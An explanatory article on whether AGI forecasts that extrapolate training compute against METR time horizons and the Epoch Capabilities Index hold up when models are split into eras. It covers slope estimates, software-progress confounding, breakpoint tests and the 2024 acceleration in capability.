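# Do AGI forecasts based on training compute survive splitting the data into eras?

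## How training compute is turned into an AGI date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Some forecasters estimate when it will arrive by surveying researchers or running prediction markets. Others extend trends in the resources used to build AI models, often training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It varies by many powers of ten, so charts put it on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.

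Compute-based forecasts appeal partly because training compute has grown so regularly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that training compute for frontier models, the most capable of their day, has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. The best-known early compute-based forecast, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, based its compute target on estimates of the brain's computing power. Another approach bases the target on the record of past AI models.

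### From a fitted line to a date

The forecaster collects two numbers for each model, its training compute and some score for its capability, and fits a straight line to capability against the logarithm of compute. The slope of that line is the scaling efficiency: the gain in measured capability per tenfold increase in training compute. Next the forecaster picks a capability level that will count as AGI, follows the line up to it and reads off the compute required. Dividing the remaining gap by the yearly growth of compute gives the date:

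years = (log10 of required compute − log10 of today's compute) / (orders of magnitude gained per year)

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* goes through most of these steps with real data. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The compute estimates came from the research group Epoch AI. The fitted line had a slope of 0.694 on two logarithmic scales, so ten times the training compute went with tasks about five times as long (10^0.694 ≈ 5). On this line, a model trained with 10^31 FLOP would complete tasks of about 2.5 months. Completing a task of 100 human years, the post's threshold for a weak form of superintelligence, would require about 10^35 FLOP of training compute.

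If a forecaster accepts that line and decides that 2.5-month tasks amount to AGI, then AGI requires a training run of 10^31 FLOP. Suppose the largest run so far used 10^27 FLOP, a round number chosen for the arithmetic. Growth of 4.5-fold a year is log10(4.5), or 0.65, orders of magnitude a year, so the wait is (31 − 27) / 0.65, or about 6.2 years. Counting from December 2026, that gives early 2033. With the 100-year threshold, the wait is 12.3 years. The growth rate matters less than the choice of threshold. Raising it from fourfold to sixfold a year shortens the wait for the 2.5-month threshold from 6.6 years to 5.1.

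When the same author kept only OpenAI's GPT models, the slope fell to 0.509, meaning that ten times as much compute went with tasks only 3.2 times as long. At that slope, lengthening tasks a thousandfold takes 5.9 orders of magnitude more compute, compared with 4.3 at the earlier slope. If compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, the increase takes 9.1 years instead of 6.7. Four data points cannot settle which slope is right, but changing only the list of models moves the date by 2.4 years.

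Forecasters must use judgment to choose the threshold for AGI, because it can't be derived from a curve fitted to the data. Sarma and colleagues list several definitions in use, from systems that match a typical worker in most professions to systems that beat the best experts at nearly every cognitive task, or that automate AI research itself. The wording of the definition alone has a large effect on the forecast date. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that could do most professions as well as a typical human was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A compute forecast obscures this choice by using a proxy such as "tasks of one month", and the forecaster still has to argue that the proxy amounts to AGI.

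### What goes into the compute figure

Most of the historical data describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. For years, this stage used nearly all of a model's training compute.

Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare possible answers, and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. This turned raw text predictors into usable assistants. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass tests, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Developers rely on this method for reasoning models, released from September 2024 on, which produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. The method has limits that matter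 for any claim about general intelligence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that it has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. A reasoning model that writes ten pages of working before each answer uses far more of it than a model that replies at once. Training compute doesn't include inference compute, so a model's measured performance can improve while its training compute stays the same.

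An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter defines software progress as the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or data. One example is the switch from LSTMs, an older neural-network design, to the transformers behind today's language models. By most estimates, the compute needed falls several-fold a year, though the uncertainty is wide. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP that uses methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference year therefore counts as 10^27 FLOP of effective compute.

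A software improvement moves the whole line on the chart to the left, because each level of capability now takes less compute. If the new line is parallel to the old one, the improvement is a level shift, which raises capability at the same compute but leaves the slope unchanged. With the post's slope of 0.694, a threefold efficiency gain would roughly double the time horizon at any given compute budget. But if an innovation helps large models more than small ones, the slope rises too, and each further tenfold increase in compute adds more capability than it would have before.

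A forecaster can easily count the same progress twice here. According to the task-length post, Qwen2 72B, a Chinese model, used about as much training compute as the older GPT-3.5 but handles much longer tasks. The fivefold gain per tenfold increase in compute therefore includes the effect of better software over the same years. A forecaster who uses this slope should pair it with the growth of raw compute. Pairing it with the faster growth of effective compute counts software progress in both the slope and the growth rate, which makes the forecast date too early. Even with raw compute, the forecast holds only while software and compute keep improving in the same proportion as before.

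One reader of the post did the whole calculation in effective compute. The reader estimated that one-month tasks would require about 3.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, a level that tenfold growth a year would reach in early 2029. The effective-compute figures were guesses the reader had asked o3 to produce, so the date does little more than illustrate the arithmetic.

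### How the time horizon is built

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with one of the measure's developers, Rein gives examples of tasks of different lengths. Picking which of a few files probably holds a password takes a person seconds, and GPT-2, a model from 2019, could already do it. Writing a short script to process a small table of data takes an experienced person a few minutes. Repairing a neural network with scrambled internal word representations takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

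To put a length on each task, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. METR (2026) describes the next step for a suite of about 230 tasks. Each model tries each task several times, typically eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve for each model:

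probability of success = sigmoid(β × (log h − log t))

The sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here t is the task's length, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and about a tenth when β is 0.6. A forecaster who requires 80% reliability therefore needs the 50% horizon to grow much further.

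The time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long a person needs to do it, not by how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the human times resemble those of a new hire who lacks background knowledge of the project.

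METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it had then. Its November update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) propagates uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks through to its results. The doubling time of the horizon moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor would shift the date without changing the slope. On the post's line, which rises 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about ten months.

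The other reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), concerns the scale. It found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps on the chart.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

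The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves a different problem. Any single benchmark, or standard test, is useful only for a while: early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Its core is one equation:

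score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is unrelated to the slope against compute. The fitting procedure finds all of these values together. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

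Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It uses no information about compute or release dates, so any relation between the ECI and training compute has to come from the data. The points are arbitrary units, but according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, the post's fivefold gain per tenfold increase in compute would equal about 11.5 ECI points.

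No ECI value means "AGI", so a forecast built on the index has to take its threshold from elsewhere, often from the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). They concede that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

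### Loss, capability and the two open questions

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates training compute, model size or data to a result. In the best-known scaling laws, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, the result is loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. Loss falls by a steady proportion each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, and this power law has held across many orders of magnitude. Forecasters sometimes use it to support AGI dates, but it only shows how well a larger model will predict the next word. Forecasting a capability, such as debugging a program for eight hours, requires its own data and its own fit. Sarma and colleagues count the unclear link between measurable quantities, such as loss and benchmark scores, and general intelligence among the main weaknesses of trend extrapolation.

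The forecast therefore depends on the capability line, which is uncertain in two ways. First, there may not be a single line. A commenter on the task-length post observed that DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two newer models trained with verifiable rewards, lie above a line through GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They may belong to a second line with a different slope, or to the same line shifted upward. Two ways to find out are to fit each period separately, known as era stratification, and to search for a breakpoint, the date or compute level at which the slope changes.

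A second question is whether the line, single or not, continues past the data. The post's author calculated that 500,000 Nvidia GB300 units running for a year at 90% utilisation would supply about 10^31 FLOP, and treated that as an optimistic upper bound. The 100-year threshold is four orders of magnitude higher.

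## One forecast fitted to all models, then refitted era by era

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* fits a slope of 0.694 to all its models together, which puts a thousandfold longer time horizon 6.7 years away. The GPT-only slope of 0.509 puts it 9.1 years away. Much of that gap may come from how fast compute happened to grow among the models in each sample, rather than from a difference between eras.

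### How well the line fits

The pooled line has an R² of 0.73, so differences in training compute account for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Release date fits the horizons even better, which the post describes as unexpected. A commenter who had worked on METR's study attributed this partly to METR's choice of frontier models, and thought that horizons would follow compute much more closely in a sample with models of many sizes. Frontier models are a poor sample for isolating the effect of compute because developers raise compute and improve software at the same time.

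The data are thinnest for the newest models. Epoch AI had no compute estimates for o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, or Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, so the analysis excludes them. METR had not yet measured models such as Grok and Llama. The pooled line is therefore fitted mostly to models from before the reasoning era, though forecasters want to use it to predict what comes after.

The 10^31 FLOP figure for 2.5-month tasks depends on what counts as a month. One reader pointed out that 24 hours of work takes a person three working days, so a 2.5-month task would occupy someone for about a year. If so, the post used calendar months of about 730 hours, and 2.5 of them make 1,825 hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, count a month as 167 working hours, which makes the same task 11 months long. If a forecaster's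 threshold is one working month, the line reaches it at only about 10^29.5 FLOP. That brings the date forward by 2.3 years, about as much as the choice between the two slopes moves it.

The hardware ceiling of 10^31 FLOP is also ambiguous, because the post doesn't define the 500,000 GB300 "units" behind it. NVIDIA lists 720 petaFLOP per second at 8-bit precision for the GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 GPUs. Half a million such racks would supply about 10^31 FLOP in a year, but they would contain 36 million GPUs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, an older NVIDIA chip. Half a million single GPUs would supply only 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, which corresponds to tasks of about 94 hours on the pooled line. Even the higher ceiling is far below the 10^35 FLOP that the line requires for century-long tasks, and the post concludes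 that no one could train such a system without a trend-breaking advance in hardware or software.

xAI's reasoning model Grok 4 has since filled one of the gaps in the data. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest of any model it gives a figure for. The pooled line, read in calendar months, predicts a time horizon of about 113 minutes for a model of that size. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a measured horizon of 109 minutes on the original task suite, with an interval from 48 to 235.

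The GPT-only slope does worse on Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and METR originally measured its horizon at 5.4 minutes. Starting from that point, the GPT-only slope predicts a horizon of only 28 minutes for Grok 4. One model with a wide interval isn't enough to tell which slope is better. We also can't tell from this comparison why Grok 4 did so well, because more than two years of software progress separate it from GPT-4.

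### What a pooled slope contains

A little algebra shows how software progress gets into a slope that is supposed to measure compute. Suppose that the horizon depends on both:

log10(horizon) = a + βc + γt

Here c is the logarithm of training compute and t is the release date in years. The coefficient β is the return on compute when software stays the same, and γ is the yearly gain when compute stays the same. In the data, later models also tend to use more compute. A second line describes that tendency:

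t = d + δc + scatter

The slope δ is the number of years that go with each tenfold increase in compute. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

log10(horizon) = (a + γd) + (β + γδ)c + scatter

A regression on compute alone therefore returns β + γδ. The extra term, γδ, is the software progress that occurs while compute rises tenfold. If compute grew more slowly, more software progress would occur during each tenfold rise, and the pooled slope would be steeper even though the effect of compute itself, β, was unchanged.

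The algebra also gives an exact form of the condition that software and compute must keep growing in their old ratio. If compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, the logarithm of the horizon rises by βg + γ a year. The pooled line gives a yearly rise of (β + γδ)g, which equals βg + γ only if δ = 1/g.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives rough values for these formulas. It estimates β at about 0.454 from models of different sizes within the same family, and software progress at about 3.5-fold a year (95% interval roughly 2-fold to 37-fold). If better software acts like extra compute, as its model assumes, γ is 0.454 × log10(3.5), or about 0.25.

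Suppose that compute growth halves, from 0.65 to 0.325 orders of magnitude a year. A thousandfold longer horizon then takes 7.6 years if software progress keeps its pace, or 11.1 years if it halves too. The pooled slope of 0.694 gives 13.3 years, later than either, because release dates and compute don't line up perfectly in the data. That makes δ smaller than 1/g, so the pooled slope includes only part of the software progress. Even with steady growth, the pooled forecast is somewhat late on these values, at 6.7 years instead of 5.5.

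The formula may also explain the low GPT-only slope. Epoch AI found that the compute behind OpenAI's flagship GPT models grew 10.9-fold a year, more than twice as fast as the field. Each tenfold increase therefore took only about a year, which left relatively little time for software progress. Multiplying the GPT-only slope by this growth rate gives a horizon that doubles every 208 days, compared with the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues measured for frontier models from 2019 to 2025. The match is this close partly by luck, because the growth rate is based on five models and has a 90% interval from 4.0-fold to 62.6-fold. Epoch AI warns against relying on this estimate.

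Even so, the match casts doubt on the 9.1-year figure. That figure uses a slope fitted to models whose compute grew about 11-fold a year, but assumes future growth of 4.5-fold a year. It therefore implies that horizons will double only every 11 months, much more slowly than they have so far. A forecaster could defend such a slowdown, but only by arguing that software progress slows when compute growth does.

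In Whitfill and colleagues' model, developers find better algorithms by running experiments, so the growth of experimental compute determines how fast software improves. If compute growth halves, software progress soon halves too, and so does the growth of the time horizon. The ratio of software progress to compute growth then stays the same after a slowdown, so a line fitted to past data remains usable.

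The argument assumes that compute, rather than researchers' time, is the bottleneck. It therefore excludes a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research without additional chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour to the model, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

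Recent evidence fits less well with a fixed ratio between progress and compute growth. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post, argues that progress was fast in 2024 and 2025 even though compute grew no faster than before. If that is right, the ratio has already changed once.

### Where to draw the boundaries

Splitting the models into eras should show whether the return on compute has changed, but the usual labels overlap. GPT-3 belongs to both a "pre-RLHF era" and a "GPT-3 era", because OpenAI released it in 2020, before applying RLHF to its language models on a large scale. Each label needs dates before it can be used to split the models.

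Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, divides the period since 2018 into four: task-specific fine-tuning, few-shot prompting of large models such as GPT-3, instruction-following with human feedback, and reasoning models and agents. A similar division for the models that METR measured looks like this:

| Era | Dates | Main change in training | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-3 | Until May 2020 | Pre-training on text | GPT-2 |
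| GPT-3 | May 2020 to early 2022 | The same method at larger scale | GPT-3 |
| Human feedback | Early 2022 to September 2024 | RLHF, starting with InstructGPT | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| Reasoning | From September 2024 | RL with verifiable rewards | o1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 4 |

The "pre-RLHF" models are those in the first two rows. METR's series has only two, GPT-2 and GPT-3. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so there would be no error from which to judge the fit's reliability.

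OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by the time of METR's study, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest models still available, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and plotted the results at the original release dates. OpenAI advertised these substitutes as equivalent to the originals in performance. Pairing the substitutes' time horizons with the originals' training compute assumes that they were equivalent in compute too.

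METR's newer task suite introduces another break in measurement between the eras. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR re-measured 14 of its 33 models, none of them from before 2023. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. GPT-4 used 1.8 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, whose horizon was left unchanged, so even the 35% drop lowers the slope between them by 0.10.

Sources also disagree about when the reasoning era began. Epoch AI dates it to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Kaliaperumal dates o1 to December but starts the era in 2024, which puts GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model released that May, on the later side. Sorting by date also mixes training methods, since developers kept releasing non-reasoning models after September 2024, such as DeepSeek-V3 that December. Sorting by training method is better for measuring how reinforcement learning affected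 the slope, though dates may be preferable for forecasting.

A commenter on the task-length post in effect proposed a later boundary, suggesting that the slope should change when reinforcement learning takes up about as much of the training budget as pre-training, which might happen during 2025. The new trend would then become visible only in 2026 and 2027, so a line fitted to models up to 2025 would show little of it.

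### Eras in the growth of compute

The best-known division of AI history into eras is based on growth in training compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected training-compute estimates for 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952. Before deep learning, compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. From about 2010 it doubled every 6 months. In late 2015, beginning with the Go-playing system AlphaGo, companies started to train models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. Compute for this large-scale group doubled about every 10 months.

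The paper divides the growth of training compute into eras, but its dataset has no measure of capability, so it offers no evidence on whether a tenfold increase in compute improved capability more in 2020 than in 2012. It is useful here mainly as a test of how well a division into eras holds up when more data arrive.

The third era in Sevilla and colleagues' analysis was always the least secure. The second era continued alongside it, with the training compute of ordinary models still doubling every 6 months. Sevilla and colleagues first chose the large-scale models by eye, then set a statistical threshold that reproduced the choice. Lowering the threshold moved the doubling time for these models only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the exact cut-off mattered little. But the main estimate came from just 16 models, and its 95% interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months overlaps with the interval of 4.3 to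 9.0 months for ordinary models. They acknowledged that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

They also described a single-trend interpretation, in which compute doubled every 4 months until the end of 2017 and every 5 months afterwards. They preferred two trends because an earlier single-trend estimate had failed to predict what happened after 2017, and because a sharp rise in company spending was a plausible separate cause of the large models.

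Epoch AI no longer uses the three-way split for its headline growth rate. Its 2022 summary of the paper, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, called the three eras one of its more speculative contributions, and the page now refers readers to a newer estimate in *Training compute of frontier AI models*. The newer estimate covers 2010 to May 2024, with about three times as many models, and Epoch AI recommends a single growth rate of 4-fold to 5-fold a year. Epoch AI also replaced the old large-scale category with a simpler one, the ten models with the most training compute at any given time. A later Epoch AI data page also gives one rate for the whole period since 2010, 4.4-fold a year.

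In the new data, training compute for large-scale models, under the earlier definition, grew 3.7-fold a year from 2010 to 2024. The 2022 paper had found 2.3-fold a year for 2016 to 2022. The periods differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the large-scale group no longer looks so much slower than the rest.

Epoch AI instead found strong evidence of a different break, a slowdown in frontier compute growth around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year. Growth for the largest language models slowed in mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds, and has been about 5-fold a year since then. This analysis did not cover the boundary at the start of deep learning, because its data begin in 2010.

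These changes in growth affect capability forecasts by altering δ in the pooled-slope formula. Suppose that compute for the largest language models grew tenfold a year before 2020 and fivefold a year afterwards. A tenfold increase would then take 1.4 years instead of one. With γ at 0.25, the pooled slope would rise by about 0.11, more than half the difference between 0.694 and 0.509, even if the effect of compute on capability and the speed of software progress stayed the same. An analyst who fitted each era separately would find a steeper slope after 2020 and could easily mistake it for higher scaling efficiency.

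Adding release date to the regression solves this in principle, but compute and date rise together so closely among frontier models that the fit can't separate their effects well. If one explains 90% of the variation in the other, the uncertainty in β is about three times as large as it would be if they were unrelated.

### What splitting costs

Each split also leaves fewer models per line. The task-length post doesn't state how many models it used, but if there were 20, a slope of 0.694 and an R² of 0.73 would give the slope a standard error (the typical size of its error from chance) of about 0.10. Three consecutive eras of equal size would each have a third of the models and about a third of the range of compute. The standard error is inversely proportional to the range and to the square root of the number of models, so it would rise by a factor of about 3 × √3, or 5.2, to about 0.52.

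With errors that large, two eras' slopes would have to differ by about 1.5 before chance became an unlikely explanation. That means the gain in task length per tenfold increase in compute would have to rise from 5-fold to about 150-fold. Reducing each era's standard error back to 0.10 would take 27 times as many models.

Analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to decide whether a more complicated fit is worth its extra parameters. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it is, up to a constant:

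BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of fitted parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the data and the fitted lines. A lower total is better. Adding lines never worsens the fit to the existing data and usually reduces the first term, so the second term penalizes the extra parameters.

Going from one line to three adds two slopes and two intercepts, which raises the BIC penalty by 4 × ln(n), where n is the number of models. With 20 models the increase is 12 points, and the three lines have to reduce the RSS by 45% to make up for it. With 100 models a 17% reduction is enough. If the analyst also uses the data to choose the two boundaries, these count as parameters too, and the required reduction with 20 models rises to 59%. Even that threshold is too low, because the search tries many boundaries and keeps the ones that happen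 to fit best.

*I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here*, a forum post about the growth of time horizons, illustrates the problem. It used software to find the best breakpoint, which was March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon. It answered the charge of overfitting with the Akaike information criterion, which is related to the BIC but has a fixed penalty of 2 per parameter. The BIC's penalty is larger with eight or more data points. The agreement between the two dates adds little support for the breakpoint, since both horizons come from the same models attempting the same tasks.

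The choice of models can matter more than the choice of criterion. Epoch AI compared a single line for compute growth with a line that changes slope once:

| Models | BIC, one line | BIC, one change of slope | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 1,351.9 | 1,358.1 | One line |
| Ten largest at any time | 239.3 | 201.4 | Change in January 2018 |
| The same without two AlphaGo versions | 222.4 | 201.5 | Change in January 2018 |
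| Notable language models since June 2017 | 682.7 | 693.2 | One line |
| Ten largest language models at any time | 151.2 | 136.3 | Change in June 2020 |

The break appears only when the analyst fits just the largest models. Removing two versions of AlphaGo almost halves the advantage of the broken line, from 38 points to 21, and raises the growth rate after the break from 3.3-fold to 4.2-fold a year. The date of the break is also uncertain. For the largest language models, its 90% interval runs from April 2019 to December 2021, which covers the release of GPT-3 and most of the period before InstructGPT. A capability fit with the same uncertainty couldn't attribute the break to either model.

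A better BIC doesn't guarantee better predictions, either. For Google DeepMind's largest models, a line with a sudden jump had a BIC 34 points lower than a single line. Epoch AI then tested both by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some of the models, fits a line to the rest and checks how well it predicts those set aside. The line with the jump predicted slightly worse, so Epoch AI kept the single line.

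Epoch AI rejected any breakpoint that would leave fewer than ten models on one side. The regression of time horizon on compute has far fewer in the early eras, with two models before RLHF and four in the entire GPT-only sample. An analyst can avoid searching for boundaries by fixing them in advance from outside events, such as the release of o1-preview. But a compute fit for the reasoning era would still need ten or more models with reliable compute estimates, and o1 and o3 have no such estimates. Every model has a release date, so a change in the pace of progress over time is much easier to test.

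## Whether capability growth over time changed pace in 2024

Testing whether the pace changed over time requires only release dates, so the test can include o1, o3 and the other reasoning models missing from the compute fits. Most analysts who have run such tests find that progress sped up in 2024, by a factor of 1.4 to 3. They disagree about the month it began, and it is unclear from the data whether the change was sudden.

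### Eight curves fitted to four measures

Epoch AI ran the broadest of these tests in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models must submit working code.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves of capability against release date. One was a straight line, which means constant progress. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, which could differ in height and slope. A third was a line that could bend once, if the bend improved the BIC. The other five curved smoothly upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI didn't allow these five to curve downwards, so only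 the pair of lines and the line with one bend could have shown a slowdown.

Epoch AI compared the curves by imitating a forecaster working in real time. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, starting with June 2024 for the ECI, and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of later models. Then it added the next model, refitted the curve and repeated the test. Epoch AI had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months, because a longer test would have used up too much of a short series.

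It also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one of them by interpolating between releases so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in all four.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress clearly sped up compared with a single line fitted to the data since 2023. Across these three measures, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

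Epoch AI checked the ranking of the curves by leaving out one model, or a tenth of the days, at a time. On each individual measure, however, several of the smoothly accelerating curves did about as well as the top-ranked one, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did so suddenly. A forecaster who extends a hyperbola gets a far earlier date from the same data than one who extends the reasoning line, which continues at a steady pace.

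Hindsight is another problem, and cross-validation can't remove it. By April 2026 it was well known that reasoning models had done well, and Epoch AI separated them from other models. A forecaster in mid-2024 would not have had that category to fit.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. That could explain the steady pace, but the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in pace.

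The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks. Both suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. This limits how useful the finding is for an AGI forecast, since most definitions of AGI include much work that no program can grade.

### Why the ECI has two pairs of growth rates

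In one analysis, Epoch AI split the models in its index by date and found growth of 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. In a later analysis, it split them by type and found growth of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

The date split follows the overall frontier, the best score any model had reached so far, from December 2021 to December 2025. The type split follows separate frontiers for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with data up to September 2026. The slower, non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and includes models that were already well behind the leaders. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, two months after o1 had reached 142.7. The rate of 6 points a year therefore applies only to non-reasoning models, and the overall frontier was already moving faster.

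The result also depends on when each split starts. In the older data, the frontier rose from 109.0 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, or 13 points a year. It then gained less than one point in the year before Claude 3 Opus. The date split averages the fast and slow periods, while the type split starts at GPT-4 and leaves out the fast one.

On these figures, the 2024 acceleration looks partly like a recovery from an unusually slow 2023, but the early scores are too uncertain to establish that. For example, the interval for GLaM's score runs from 89 to 116, and Epoch AI advises caution with any score from before 2023.

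The scores also change because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new benchmark results arrive. Between the two analyses, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 to 153.1, and the older Llama 3-70B's rose from 119.1 to 122.6.

The two faster rates lead to similar forecasts. If 5 points equal one doubling of the time horizon, a thousandfold longer horizon is about 50 points away. That takes 3.2 years at 15.5 points a year, 3.6 years at 14, and 6 years at the older rate of 8.3. The forecast therefore depends far more on whether the faster pace lasts than on how Epoch AI divides the models.

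### How firmly the data point to April 2024

Ho and colleagues searched for a break on the scale that became the ECI and also found one in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 of their units per year before the break and 0.689 per year after it (about 8.4 and 16.4 ECI points), a 1.95-fold acceleration. These rates closely match those from Epoch AI's date split, but both analyses use the same collection of benchmark results, so the match adds little independent support.

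Ho and colleagues also measured how often their method gives a false positive. They simulated models whose capability grew at a constant rate, gave them noisy benchmark scores and ran the search. The method detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds of a real one by only 1/0.38, or 2.6, which would raise a 50% probability to 72%. The historical break also fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set for detection.

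To test its date split, Epoch AI compared a single line with a bent one on 17 frontier models, and the bent line scored 3.4 points better on the BIC. Epoch AI translates this into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are 5.7 times as likely under the bent line as under the single line. Someone who started with odds of four to one on a single line would then be 59% confident in the bent line. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the frontier models 2,000 times, the bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of the resamples. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for its date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

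One of the 17 frontier scores may belong to a later model. The older data contain a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. In the newer data, Epoch AI lists a May version that scores 127.2 and a September version that scores 132.7. The older analysis seems to have paired the September score with the May date, which falls just after the point where the fitted line bends.

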